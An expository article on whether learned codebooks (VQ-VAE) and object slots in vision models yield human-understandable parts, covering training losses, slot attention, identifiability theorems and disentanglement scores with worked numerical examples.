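# Whether learned codebooks and object slots give parts that people can understand, and what they reveal of a model's latent knowledge

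## What codebooks and slots are, and why their parts might make sense to people

Codebooks and slots are two designs that make a neural network describe an image in separate pieces. A codebook is a learned, finite list of vectors (rows of numbers), and a network with a codebook must represent each region of an image with an entry from that list. Slots are a small set of vectors, usually fewer than a dozen, that divide the regions of an image among themselves. Their designers intend each slot to represent a single object. Both designs learn from images without labels such as "wheel" or "cube".

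Researchers first wanted codebooks for compressing and generating images, and slots for handling scenes that combine familiar objects in new ways. They also came to hope that codes and slots would match parts people recognise, so that a person could look inside a vision model and see what it has detected. Such parts might even reveal a model's latent knowledge, which is information it uses internally but does not state in its output. Whether this hope is reasonable depends a good deal on how the designs work and on what "understandable" means.

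### From dense features to codes

An ordinary vision model cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each one, often hundreds of numbers long. These vectors are the model's dense features. A property like redness or roundness is represented by a pattern across many of the numbers rather than by a single number, and each number is part of many such patterns. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) criticizes dense vectors in language models because they mix different pieces of information, and because every number is always active to some degree, so no feature is ever fully off. The same criticism applies to image models.

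Vector quantisation replaces each continuous vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built this operation into an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and named the result the VQ-VAE (vector quantised variational autoencoder). An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, and the model keeps only the index number of the codebook entry closest to each vector. A decoder then looks up those entries and rebuilds the image from them alone. The paper tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using images of 128 by 128 pixels, a 32 by 32 grid and a codebook of 512 entries. This reduced each photograph to 1,024 index numbers, about 43 times fewer bits than the original, and the rebuilt pictures looked only slightly blurrier.

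As an example of the lookup, take a codebook with four entries in two dimensions: code 1 is (0, 0), code 2 is (4, 0), code 3 is (0, 4) and code 4 is (4, 4). Suppose the encoder gives (3, 1) for one patch and (0.5, 3) for another. The squared distances from (3, 1) to the four codes are 10, 2, 18 and 10, so the first patch gets code 2. From (0.5, 3) they are 9.25, 21.25, 1.25 and 13.25, so the second gets code 3. The model's whole description of the two patches is "2, 3", and the decoder receives (4, 0) and (0, 4), without the information that distinguished (3, 1) from (4, 0).

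Training has to shape the encoder, the decoder and the codebook together, and it does so by pushing down a sum of three losses. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, write the sum as follows, with x for the image, x̂ for its reconstruction, z for the encoder's output and e for the chosen entry:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. The second, the codebook loss, moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the chosen entry, so that the outputs do not move away faster than the codebook can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight, β, to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.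 In the toy case, the first patch adds 2 to the codebook loss and 0.5 to the commitment loss, and a training step moves code 2 slightly from (4, 0) towards (3, 1). Over many images, each entry drifts towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, much as K-means clustering places its cluster centres.

The lookup blocks the gradients that the encoder needs to learn. Gradients measure how a small change in each number would change the loss, and a small change in (3, 1) doesn't change the output, because the nearest entry stays the same. The VQ-VAE avoids this problem with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input, (4, 0), to the encoder's output, (3, 1). Suppose that, according to this gradient, a smaller first coordinate would give a better picture. The encoder's output then shifts to the left, and if it passes the halfway line at 2, the next lookup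 returns code 1. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the copied gradients as biased but effective.

Only entries matched to a patch receive updates. This leads to a common failure that *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) calls codebook collapse, in which a small subset of the entries gets all the gradients and the rest stay unused. Wu and colleagues address this by counting how often the model uses each entry and moving rarely used ones next to a current encoder output.

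Codebooks like these are now routine in image generation. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) covers the three families in wide use. Vector quantisation is the version described above. Product quantisation cuts each vector into pieces and gives each piece its own codebook, while scalar quantisation rounds every number separately. The basic training objective does not refer to meaning in any of them. Training favours entries that help the decoder rebuild the image, so any match between an entry and something a person would recognise is a by-product.

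### Slots and the competition for patches

A VQ-VAE codes each grid position separately, so a cube that covers forty positions gets forty codes, and nothing marks them as belonging to one object. Slot attention adds this grouping. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *QASA* (2026), a recent variant, calls it a mainstream paradigm for learning about objects without labels.

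The algorithm starts by drawing a few slot vectors at random from one learned distribution. It then refines them over several rounds. In each round it compares every patch vector xᵢ with every slot vector sⱼ and converts the comparisons into shares:

a(i, j) = exp(m(i, j)) / Σₗ exp(m(i, l)), where m(i, j) = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps that bring patches and slots to a common length D, and the dot product is large when the two resulting vectors point the same way. Taking exponentials and dividing by their total is called a softmax. The total here runs over the slots, so the shares of any one patch add up to one across the slots, and one slot can take a larger share of a patch only if other slots take less. Ordinary attention divides by a total over the patches, which would let every slot put its full weight on the same conspicuous object.

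Next, another learned linear map transforms the patch vectors, and each slot takes an average of the results, weighted by its shares. A small recurrent network then merges that average into the slot's old value. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. All slots use the same learned parameters, so any slot can hold any kind of object from any part of the picture.

Picture a scene with a red cube and a blue ball, two patches each, and two slots. Let the red patches be (4, 0) and the blue ones (0, 4), and let the random start put slot A at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, drop the learned maps and the recurrent network, so that each slot simply becomes its weighted average. In the first round slot A's match with a red patch is 4 × 0.6 / √2, about 1.70, against 1.13 for slot B, and the softmax turns these into shares of 64% and 36%. From there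 the gap widens fast:

| Round | Slot A at the start of the round | Slot A's share of each red patch | Slot A's share of each blue patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.40) | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | (2.55, 1.45) | 96% | 4% |
| 3 | (3.83, 0.17) | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Slot A started slightly closer to red and now has the cube, and slot B, by symmetry, has the ball. The random start matters because if both slots had begun at (0.5, 0.5), each would have kept half of every patch for ever. Real models behave similarly. In the attention maps that Locatello and colleagues plotted, the first round still put parts of several objects into one slot, but the slots had separated by the second round.

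A decoder then redraws the picture from the slots. In the original design, it processes each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of a grid, adds information about position, and runs a convolutional network that outputs three colour values and one mask value per pixel. A softmax across the slots' masks sets how much each slot contributes to each pixel, and the weighted sum of the colour values is the reconstruction. Training minimises its squared error. *QASA* describes later versions that rebuild the features of a pretrained vision model instead of pixels, and others that use stronger decoders.

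The softmax guarantees that the image is divided among the slots, but not that the divisions follow objects. Slots presumably tend to match objects because a slot's vector has limited room, and one red cube takes less information to describe than half a cube and half a ball. But on a dataset of simple block shapes, one of the five training runs of Locatello and colleagues settled on cutting the images into stripes. Its reconstruction error was much higher than in the other runs, which made the failure easy to spot. Uniform backgrounds also usually ended up spread across all the slots when one would have been enough.

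### Blocks within a slot

Slots separate objects from one another, but an object's colour, shape and position are still mixed together within its slot, as they are in dense features. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) point out in *Neural Systematic Binder* that an object with a new combination of properties, such as a green cylinder, therefore produces an unfamiliar slot vector, even if training included many green objects and cylinders.

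Their remedy cuts each slot into blocks of equal length. The slots compete for patches as before, in a step called spatial binding. In the next step, factor binding, each block receives only its own segment of the incoming average, and its own small recurrent network updates it separately from the other blocks. The model then compares each block with a memory of learned prototype vectors and replaces it with a weighted mixture of them. Block 1 of every slot shares one memory, block 2 of every slot shares another, and so on. The hope is that one memory will come to hold prototypes for colours and another for shapes.

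Wu and colleagues combine the two designs by replacing the soft mixture with a hard choice of one code from a separate codebook for each block. Separate codebooks also need fewer entries. If objects vary only in colour and shape, with c colours and s shapes, a codebook for whole slots needs c × s entries, one for every combination, whereas separate codebooks need c + s. With five of each, that is 25 entries versus 10. One of their test datasets has 137 colours, 3 shapes and 2 materials, which make 822 combinations but only 142 separate values. When they tried whole-slot codes on simple rendered scenes, the model could neither pick out the objects cleanly nor rebuild the image.

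Equal blocks are convenient, but there is no particular reason colour and shape should need the same number of dimensions. *LinSlot* (2026) argues that the uniform split may be limiting the quality of these representations. It treats each property as a linear subspace of the slot, a set of directions that can lie anywhere in the vector, and adds the properties' contributions together. Wu and colleagues list a different problem among their model's limitations, which is that position and pose vary continuously but everything in the model is discrete.

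### The case for readability

A person can go through a finite codebook, for example one with 512 codes, and look up the inputs where each code appears. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a language model code that appears mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", which a person might reasonably guess has to do with fire. They argue that this method is more trustworthy for codes than for ordinary neurons because codes are either on or off, while a neuron's weak activations may carry important information that nobody inspects.

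This is only useful if a code keeps its meaning from one image to the next. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) give a reason why it might in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*. In their model, each dimension of the representation has its own short list of permitted numbers, so the model has to build many descriptions by recombining a few values. A decoder that treats a value the same way in every combination can be simpler than one that handles each combination as a special case. They also heavily penalise large network weights to favour the simple decoder, and their tests show that the method needs both the short lists and the penalty. They conjecture that the simplest mapping will also be close to the true one. The design has to include some constraint of this kind, because unlabelled data alone do not in general identify the true properties. The argument applies well to blocks,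 whose codes recombine within every object, but less well to a plain VQ-VAE, where each of the 512 vectors can change without affecting the others.

Another attraction is that if each location in an image has exactly one code, the model's description of the image is also a map of it. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest, as part of a broader effort to build models that are interpretable by design. It learns 1,024 prototypes from the features of a frozen pretrained vision model. For each image, it selects at most 16 prototypes and assigns every location to one of them. The paper contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which also extract a dictionary of features from a model but allow several features to be active at the same place in different degrees. A second layer of small codebooks records how each instance differs from its prototype, so different types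 of wheel can share a wheel prototype.

In this case, readability of this kind seems to lose little information, at least for recognising what is in a photograph. Everything the decoder receives about an image passes through the index numbers, and a simple classifier on the decoder's output still reaches 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 83.4% for the unmodified pretrained model.

Discrete units are also easy to swap, which lets people test what each one does. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which clusters the blocks of slots into discrete concepts, lists four ways to inspect a unit. A person can ask for examples of it, compare its examples with those of another unit, replace it with another and see how the redrawn image changes, or look up the units closest to it. Wu and colleagues ran the replacement test on a rendered scene of simple solids, changing one code in one block of one object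 at a time. Changing block 7 altered the object's colour and generally left its shape, size and position unchanged, although one swap made a cylinder disappear. Changing block 3 both moved and resized the object, probably because nearer objects look bigger, so position and size vary together in these images. The other objects in the scene did not change.

The same test works outside vision. Tamkin and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of digits generated by an artificial machine with 100 states. They found codes that marked particular states, then replaced one state's codes with another's partway through the model's computation. The model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those of the new state.

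The founding papers mostly do not make this case. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) note in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* that van den Oord and colleagues never claimed interpretability for the VQ-VAE, though several later papers did. The closest the original paper comes is an experiment on speech. Van den Oord and colleagues matched each of 128 codes to the one of 41 phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) that it most often accompanied. Guessing phonemes from these matches was correct 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for a random set of codes. This is striking because the model had no phoneme labels in training. Still, about half the guesses were wrong, possibly because, as a footnote suggests, the encoder and decoder could make the meaning of a code depend on the codes before it.

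Slots have a similar history. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) argues for symbol-like object representations in the hope of achieving human-level generalisation. In the slot attention paper, Locatello and colleagues suggest looking at the attention masks to see how a model has divided an image. They call this a possible step towards more transparent predictions, but say that more work is needed on whether the masks explain the network's outputs. In its comparison of methods, *Neural Concept Binder* rates the VQ-VAE as not inspectable and ordinary slots as only partly inspectable.

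### Five things "understandable" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the same word for at least five different properties, and a unit can have one of them but lack another.

A unit is consistent if it stands for the same thing in every image where it appears, and unique if that thing is a single concept. Block 3 in the model of Wu and colleagues covers both position and size, so it could be consistent without being unique. Eaton and colleagues treat consistency, uniqueness and the separation of different concepts into different codes as necessary for interpretability. A milder fault is when two units stand for the same concept. *Neural Concept Binder* gives the example of two clusters that both stand for purple, which a person can merge.

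Whether people can name a unit is a separate question from whether it is consistent. After training, the 1,024 entries in the dictionary of Pardyl and colleagues have index numbers but no names. Somebody has to look at the examples for an entry and call it "wheel", and a perfectly consistent unit could still pick out something that no language has a word for.

Predicting what the model will do from its units is much harder. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) calls the strict version simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Even linear models and decision trees fail this test when they are large enough. Codebook and slot models fail it too, because a deep network computes the units and usually another one turns them into an output. A looser test is whether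 someone who sees the list of active units can guess what the model will do. For that, a list of 16 units has an obvious advantage over hundreds of dense vectors.

Finally, changing a unit may or may not have the effect that its description leads people to expect. Examples alone cannot settle this, because a code might appear with every mention of fire and still have no effect on what the model does next. Tamkin and colleagues therefore treat the label they read off a code's examples as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the code. A swap might also change the output in the same way every time without anyone being able to say what the change was.

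## What can be proved about recovering meaningful parts without labels

In some cases, researchers can prove that a model's codes or slots must capture the variables that produced the images, if the model fits the images perfectly and assumptions about how they were produced hold. These variables, called factors, are properties that vary across the data, such as an object's size or colour. Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as listing them in a different order.

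### Why unlabelled images are not enough

If a few statistically independent factors determine each image through an unknown nonlinear function, those factors cannot be identified from the images alone. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established this basic result in 1999 for independent component analysis, the statistical problem of separating mixed signals into independent sources. For any two observed variables, they showed how to construct a function of both that is independent of the first. So if independence were the only test, the brightness of a single pixel could count as one of the sources.

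Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version for disentanglement, which is the attempt to give each factor its own part of a representation. The simplest example has two factors. Let every image show one ball with size s and colour c, where positive values mean larger or redder than average and negative values mean smaller or bluer. Both factors are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

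u = (s + c) / √2, v = (c − s) / √2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. This means u and v are independent standard normal variables, like s and c. A decoder that receives u and v can compute s = (u − v)/√2 and c = (u + v)/√2 and then draw the same ball as before. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, so we can't tell them apart from unlabelled images, however many we have.

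To a person, though, they are very different:

| Ball | Size and colour (s, c) | Rotated variables (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Large and red | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Large and blue | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Small and red | −1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Small and blue | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

Repainting the large red ball blue changes one true factor but both rotated variables. The variable u runs from "small and blue" to "large and red", a valid direction in the data that no one has a word for.

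*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this ambiguity as an old problem in linear models with normal variables. The ambiguity disappears in linear models if the factors don't follow a bell curve. If size and colour were both uniform, the balls would fill a square when plotted, and a rotation would visibly turn the square into a diamond. But uniform factors don't remove the ambiguity if the function can be nonlinear. A model can stretch each uniform factor into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and convert the results back into uniform variables. On a scale from 0 to 1, a ball with size 0.9 and colour 0.5 then gets the values 0.82 and 0.18. Raising only its colour to 0.9 changes them to 0.97 and 0.50, so both variables still mix size with colour.

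Locatello and colleagues proved that two or more independent factors with a probability density can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere, while the overall distribution stays the same. An algorithm given only images can't match both the true factors and a remixed version of them.

There is some disagreement about how much this matters. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, a paper from 2026, argues that if the true process is not uniquely recoverable, the idea of concepts as fundamental explanatory variables loses its significance. This seems too strong for trained models, since a model can still learn size and colour even if the images don't guarantee that it will. Locatello and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion. Their theorem concerns arbitrary processes, and real ones may have structure that a method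 can exploit, but only if the method has a built-in preference for certain solutions and that preference suits the data.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes an assumption of this sort. If an image is treated as a list of pixel values, a slight increase in size produces one list of changes to those values, and a slight increase in colour produces another. The paper assumes that the two lists of changes are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero. This is plausible for a ball, because growth changes pixels at the edge while repainting mostly changes pixels inside. For the rotated variables u and v, the dot product is half the difference between the squared lengths of the size and colour lists, so u and v satisfy the assumption only if size and colour change the picture by exactly equal amounts. The assumption is less plausible for size and distance from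 the camera, which both move the ball's outline.

Other researchers add information instead. In *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), the model also observes attributes of each input, and the theory shows which concepts those attributes make identifiable. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) compares classes of inputs to find the concepts on which they differ, which requires class labels but not concept labels. The paper reports that some concepts still remained entangled, such as skin, eyes and face shape for the class "Age".

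### Sharp jumps and a recoverable grid

Another approach is to keep the images unlabelled and try to recover less detail. In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) try to recover only the range that a ball's size falls in, not its exact size. They allow the unknown function to be any diffeomorphism, which is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. They also let the factors be correlated, since the properties people use to describe scenes usually are (bananas tend to be yellow).

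In return, they require the density of the factors to have sharp jumps. A rotation of two normal factors can't be detected because it moves points around circles of equal density, and more complicated smooth functions can move points along contours in the same way. A jump in density blocks this movement. A diffeomorphism can bend the space of factors, but it can't remove or create a jump.

Consider balls whose size runs from 0 to 3 and whose colour runs from 0, the bluest, to 2, the reddest. Let these be the shares of the balls in each cell of a grid, with the balls spread evenly within each cell:

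| | Size 0 to 1 | Size 1 to 2 | Size 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 1 to 2 | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Colour 0 to 1 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The factors are not independent. Three quarters of the smallest balls are in the bluer half, compared with 29% of the middle-sized ones. But the density jumps at sizes 1 and 2 whether the ball is bluish or reddish, and at colour 1 for every size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call these independent discontinuities, because where the density jumps along one factor does not depend on the value of the other.

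An unknown function now turns size and colour into images, and the straight borders of the grid become curved surfaces in the space of images. These surfaces still mark sudden changes in how common the images are. The learner must find a smooth, invertible map from images to two variables that makes all the borders straight again and parallel to the axes. Variables that mix size and colour by rotation fail this test because their borders run diagonally.

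The theorem guarantees that any map that passes puts every ball in the right cell. The proof follows the borders from the true factors to the images to the learned variables. It first shows that each original border becomes exactly one border in the new grid, and then that borders of the same factor stay together as borders of one learned variable. The second step depends on crossings, because an invertible map can't separate two borders that cross or join two that don't. To ensure enough crossings, the theorem requires a "backbone", a set of borders, one per factor, that meet at a single point and each cross all the borders of the other factors. Finally, the proof shows that each factor's borders stay in the same order or are exactly reversed.

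A ball's level on a factor is then the number of borders it has passed. A ball with size 1.7 and colour 0.4 has passed one of the two size borders and no colour border, so its levels are 1 and 0. Every successful map gives the same levels "up to permutation and axis reversal". Permutation means that colour may come out as the first variable and size as the second, and reversal means that the levels of size may run from large to small. This leaves up to 8 possible arrangements for two factors and about 3.7 billion for ten. None of them moves a ball to a different cell, so this ambiguity is much milder than a rotation, and someone could resolve it by looking at a few balls from each cell. But the theorem doesn't determine which variable is size. It also doesn't guarantee that the factors are separated within a cell, where sizes 1.1 and 1.9 share a level and the learned variables may still mix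 size with colour.

The theorem starts from a map whose density already has jumps in the right places and then cuts each variable at the jumps. The VQ-VAE instead learns whichever entries help to rebuild the image, so the theorem does not prove that codebooks work. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that neither the VQ-VAE nor the quantised model of Hsu and colleagues has a supporting theory of this kind. They also note that their result concerns continuous factors that a model divides into ranges, so it does not cover a factor such as shape, which has only a few separate values. In a later paper, the same group credits Kong and colleagues (2024) with a guarantee for discrete concepts, based on a hierarchy of causes, but adds that realistic methods built on such principles have yet to appear.

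It is uncertain whether real data have the kind of jumps the theorem requires. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that gravity would produce one, since people and most objects either stand or lie flat and seldom lean at 45 degrees, whatever the background. In NASA's catalogue of planets around other stars, they found sharp changes in density that formed a grid in planet radius and stellar magnitude. Both examples are suggestive, but the theorem needs true discontinuities along the whole length of each border, and any estimate from a finite sample smooths these into steep slopes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect that steep slopes might be enough if the unknown function were slightly less flexible, but they leave this to future work.

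They tested the idea on a simple case with two correlated factors, a four-by-four grid, 50,000 samples and a linear function. Their method recovered the grid, whereas standard linear independent component analysis returned it rotated and sheared. Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, later turned the principle into Cliff, a training criterion for nonlinear models.

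### When a slot must hold one object

For slots the problem is slightly different, because the aim is to keep whole groups of factors together. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) assume that each object has its own group of numbers, which they call its true slot, and that a generator draws the image from all the true slots. A model is slot-identifiable if each true slot zₖ corresponds to exactly one learned slot ẑⱼ through a smooth invertible function:

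ẑⱼ = hₖ(zₖ)

Each learned slot provably contains all the information about its object and none about any other. The proof depends on two properties of the generator, compositionality and irreducibility.

Compositionality means that each pixel depends on at most one slot. If images show a cube and a ball that vary only in colour and horizontal position, a model could store both colours in slot A and both positions in slot B and still rebuild every image perfectly. But each pixel at the cube's edge would then depend on slot A for its colour and on slot B for whether the cube covers it, which compositionality rules out.

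Irreducibility prevents one slot from holding two objects. It requires that an object's pixels can't be split into two sets that share no information. The information in a set of pixels is measured by the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which counts the independent ways the slot's numbers can change those pixels. Colour and position can change the left half of the cube in two independent ways, and the same is true of the right half. The whole cube can also change in only two ways, because its halves share one colour and one position. That is less than the total of four for the halves counted separately, so the halves share information and belong together. The cube and the ball can each change in two independent ways, and together they can change in four, so a slot that held both would be reducible.

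If the true generator has both properties, then any model that is invertible and has a compositional decoder must be slot-identifiable. Suppose a learned slot encoded information about both the cube and the ball. It has space for only two numbers, so it couldn't hold everything about the cube and something about the ball too. Some of the information would have to go into another slot, and at least one pixel would then depend on two slots, which a compositional decoder doesn't allow. The theorem doesn't require objects to be independent, which is helpful because separate objects can be correlated, as when a coffee cup makes a table more likely.

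Existing models don't quite meet these conditions. In the original slot attention decoder, for example, a softmax gives every slot at least a tiny share of every pixel. Brady and colleagues remark that no object-centric method explicitly optimises compositionality, but suggest that the successful ones may achieve it to some degree through other features of their design. They measure how far a decoder is from compositional with a "compositional contrast". For each pair of slots, they multiply how strongly a pixel depends on one by how strongly it depends on the other, then add up the products over all pairs and pixels. A pixel with strengths 3 and 0 contributes nothing, and one with strengths 3 and 0.5 contributes 1.5. The total is zero only for a compositional decoder. Using the contrast in training takes a lot of computation, because it is itself made of derivatives.

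The argument about room also fails if the slots have too much of it. The theorem assumes that the learned slots have exactly as many numbers as the true ones, but practical models usually have more. Brady and colleagues trained slot attention and two other models on pictures of simple shapes, giving each slot 16 numbers for an object with five properties. In all three models, slots also carried some information about other objects, which the decoders presumably ignored. A slot with a clean mask around the cube may therefore hold information about other objects too, and a person who reads slots by their masks could miss it.

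Real scenes violate the assumptions too. Reflections, translucent objects and borders where one object partly hides another can all make a pixel depend on two objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition so that objects may interact, provided that parts of the same object interact in a more complex way than parts of different objects. Suppose a pixel on a shiny cube shows the reflection of a cylinder, with a value equal to the cube's shininess times the cylinder's brightness. The shininess changes how strongly the pixel depends on the brightness, so the two effects don't simply add, but nothing else in the scene changes that relationship. The theorem permits interactions of this order between objects but requires interactions of a higher order within each object. The earlier result is the special case in which different objects don't interact.

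*Interaction Asymmetry* also includes a penalty that takes little enough computation to use in training. Its decoder gives each pixel attention weights over the slots, and the penalty adds up the products of the weights for every pair of slots. A pixel with weights 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty, and one that depends on a single slot adds nothing. This partly fills the gap pointed out in the 2023 paper, but the penalty only approximates the condition in the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a model trained with it.

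A proof can also rest on an assumption about the slots rather than the decoder. In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) assume that the slots across the dataset follow a mixture of distributions, and prove that the slots are identifiable up to an equivalence relation. In *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities*, Kori, Toni and Glocker combine slots from several views of the scene to handle objects that hide each other.

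### Properties inside a slot

Even perfect slot identifiability doesn't solve the rotation problem within each slot. The function hₖ can be any smooth invertible function, including one that rotates an object's size and colour by 45 degrees. The model would then have found the object without separating its size from its colour, which blocks are meant to do.

*LinSlot* proves that, taking the slots as given, blocks can be identified up to their order and a shift in their values under three conditions. Each slot must be the sum of contributions from its blocks, and each contribution must be a piecewise affine function of its block, meaning a function made of straight or flat pieces. The values of a block must cluster around a fixed set of concepts, such as red, green and blue, with a normal distribution around each. The blocks together must have no more dimensions than the slot.

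A further condition is that no block's number of concepts may equal the product of the numbers for two other blocks. Six colours, three shapes and two materials would break this rule, presumably because six clusters could then be either the colours or the combinations of shape and material. A more serious restriction is that the blocks must vary independently of each other. This excludes correlations such as the one between being yellow and being a banana, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues allow.

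The theorem of Brady and colleagues recovers each slot only up to an arbitrary smooth function. Such a function can destroy the additive structure that the *LinSlot* theorem needs to divide slots into properties, so the two results can't simply be chained. A full guarantee from pixels to properties would have to establish both the slots and their division at once.

Partial guarantees may be more realistic. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares the factors behind two groups of observed variables and separates those that influence both groups from those that influence only one. For example, if one group of pixels depends on the lighting and the cube's size and colour, and another depends on the lighting and the ball's colour, the comparison would separate the cube's properties from both the lighting and the ball's colour. The cube's size and colour could still be mixed, since they influence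 the same group.

### True factors and human concepts

All of these theorems assume that some set of variables generated the data, and at best they guarantee that a model can recover that set. Artificial scenes have such a set because a programmer specified it, but it need not match the concepts people use. For example, a renderer may store colour as amounts of red, green and blue light. A model that recovered these three numbers exactly would meet the theorems' standard, but none of its variables would mean "orange" or "brown", and a person would have to combine all three to identify either colour.

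Nobody has written a list of the factors in photographs, and each theorem's assumptions partly decide what counts as a factor. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally agreed definition of an object. Theirs resembles some principles from the psychology of perception, such as the idea that things which move together belong together. But if a cup and its saucer always moved together in the data, they would share a position and be one object under the rank condition, although most people would consider them two.

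Barin Pacela and colleagues suggest that quantised factors are often a natural representation for people, who perceive a continuous range of colours but think of "red" and "blue". This supports dividing factors into ranges, but not the particular ranges that a model finds. In their theorem, the borders between ranges lie where the data suddenly become more or less common. In a collection of photographs of London buses, there might be a border around one shade of paint, regardless of where English speakers divide red from orange.

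Even a successful method doesn't name the variables it recovers. It might output that variable 2 has level 1, but the variables can be permuted and their levels reversed, so nothing in the numbers indicates "colour" or "blue". As with the entries of a codebook, a person adds the words afterwards, and can choose the wrong ones even when the model's final answers are right. The distribution of the images also contains no information about how anyone describes them, so researchers have to show the recovered variables to people to find out whether they are ones that people would have chosen.

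## Experiments on artificial scenes whose true factors are known

Unlike photographs, rendered images come with a record of their true factors, which are the settings a program used to draw the scene. Researchers can compare these settings with what a model has learned.

CLEVR, a popular dataset of artificial scenes, shows simple solids on a plain background. Each solid is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours, two sizes and two materials, at a random position. CLEVR-Easy varies only shape, colour and position. Shapes3D shows a single object in a room and varies six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the viewing angle. Because these factors are recorded for every image, a researcher can work out whether a unit that predicts colour also predicts size without looking at the images.

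### Scoring units against the true factors

Hsu and colleagues measure how well units match factors with three scores. Two of them use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's value reduces the uncertainty about a factor. Dividing the mutual information between unit j and factor i by the total uncertainty about factor i gives N(i, j), which ranges from 0, when the unit's value gives no information about the factor, to 1, when it determines the factor exactly.

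Modularity is high if each unit carries information about only one factor. For each unit, the score takes the largest N and divides it by the sum over all factors. It then averages these ratios over the units and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. With U units and F factors, this gives:

modularity = ( (1/U) Σⱼ [ maxᵢ N(i, j) / Σᵢ N(i, j) ] − 1/F ) / (1 − 1/F)

Compactness is the same calculation with units and factors swapped, so it is high if each factor appears in only one unit. Explicitness measures how much of each factor a simple linear predictor can recover from all the units together.

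Suppose a model has three units, the images vary in size and colour, and the values of N are as follows:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ratios for the units are 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.97, and rescaling gives a modularity of 0.93. For compactness, size has a ratio of 1 but colour has only 0.5/1.1, or 0.45, and the rescaled average is 0.59. A person could trust that units 2 and 3 are about colour but would need both to find out which colour. The rotated variables u and v from the earlier example of the balls have a much lower modularity of 0, because each is equally informative about size and colour, which makes both ratios 1/2.

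DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) is an older set of scores, computed by training probes to predict each factor and checking which units the probes rely on. Singh and colleagues adapted it to SysBinder, their model that divides slots into blocks. They match each slot to a true object by how much their regions overlap, train one probe per factor, and add up the importance of each block's numbers. A block gets a disentanglement score of 1 if only one factor's probe uses it and 0 if all the probes use it equally. By this measure, SysBinder's blocks separated properties much better than earlier slot models did, even in scenes with textured surfaces.

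Both sets of scores are computed without involving people, using the renderer's list as the right answer. Mutual information also doesn't depend on how a unit's values are arranged, so a unit that numbers the eight colours in a random order gets the same modularity as one that puts similar colours next to each other.

### Short lists of permitted values

Hsu and colleagues call their model QLAE (quantised-latent autoencoder). It limits each number in the representation to one of ten values, penalises large weights, and uses twice as many numbers as there are factors. On Shapes3D its modularity averaged 0.95, compared with 0.72 for a VQ-VAE and 0.41 for an ordinary autoencoder. One trained QLAE, which the paper plots in detail, reached 0.99.

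That model had a compactness of only 0.53, against 0.62 for β-TCVAE, a rival method that penalises statistical dependence between its variables. A model that uses more units than there are factors must lose some compactness, because at least two units must share a factor or one unit must mix several. Hsu and colleagues consider modularity the more important score. This seems right for readability, since a unit that mixes factors can lead the reader to a wrong conclusion, while a redundant unit just takes some extra time to read.

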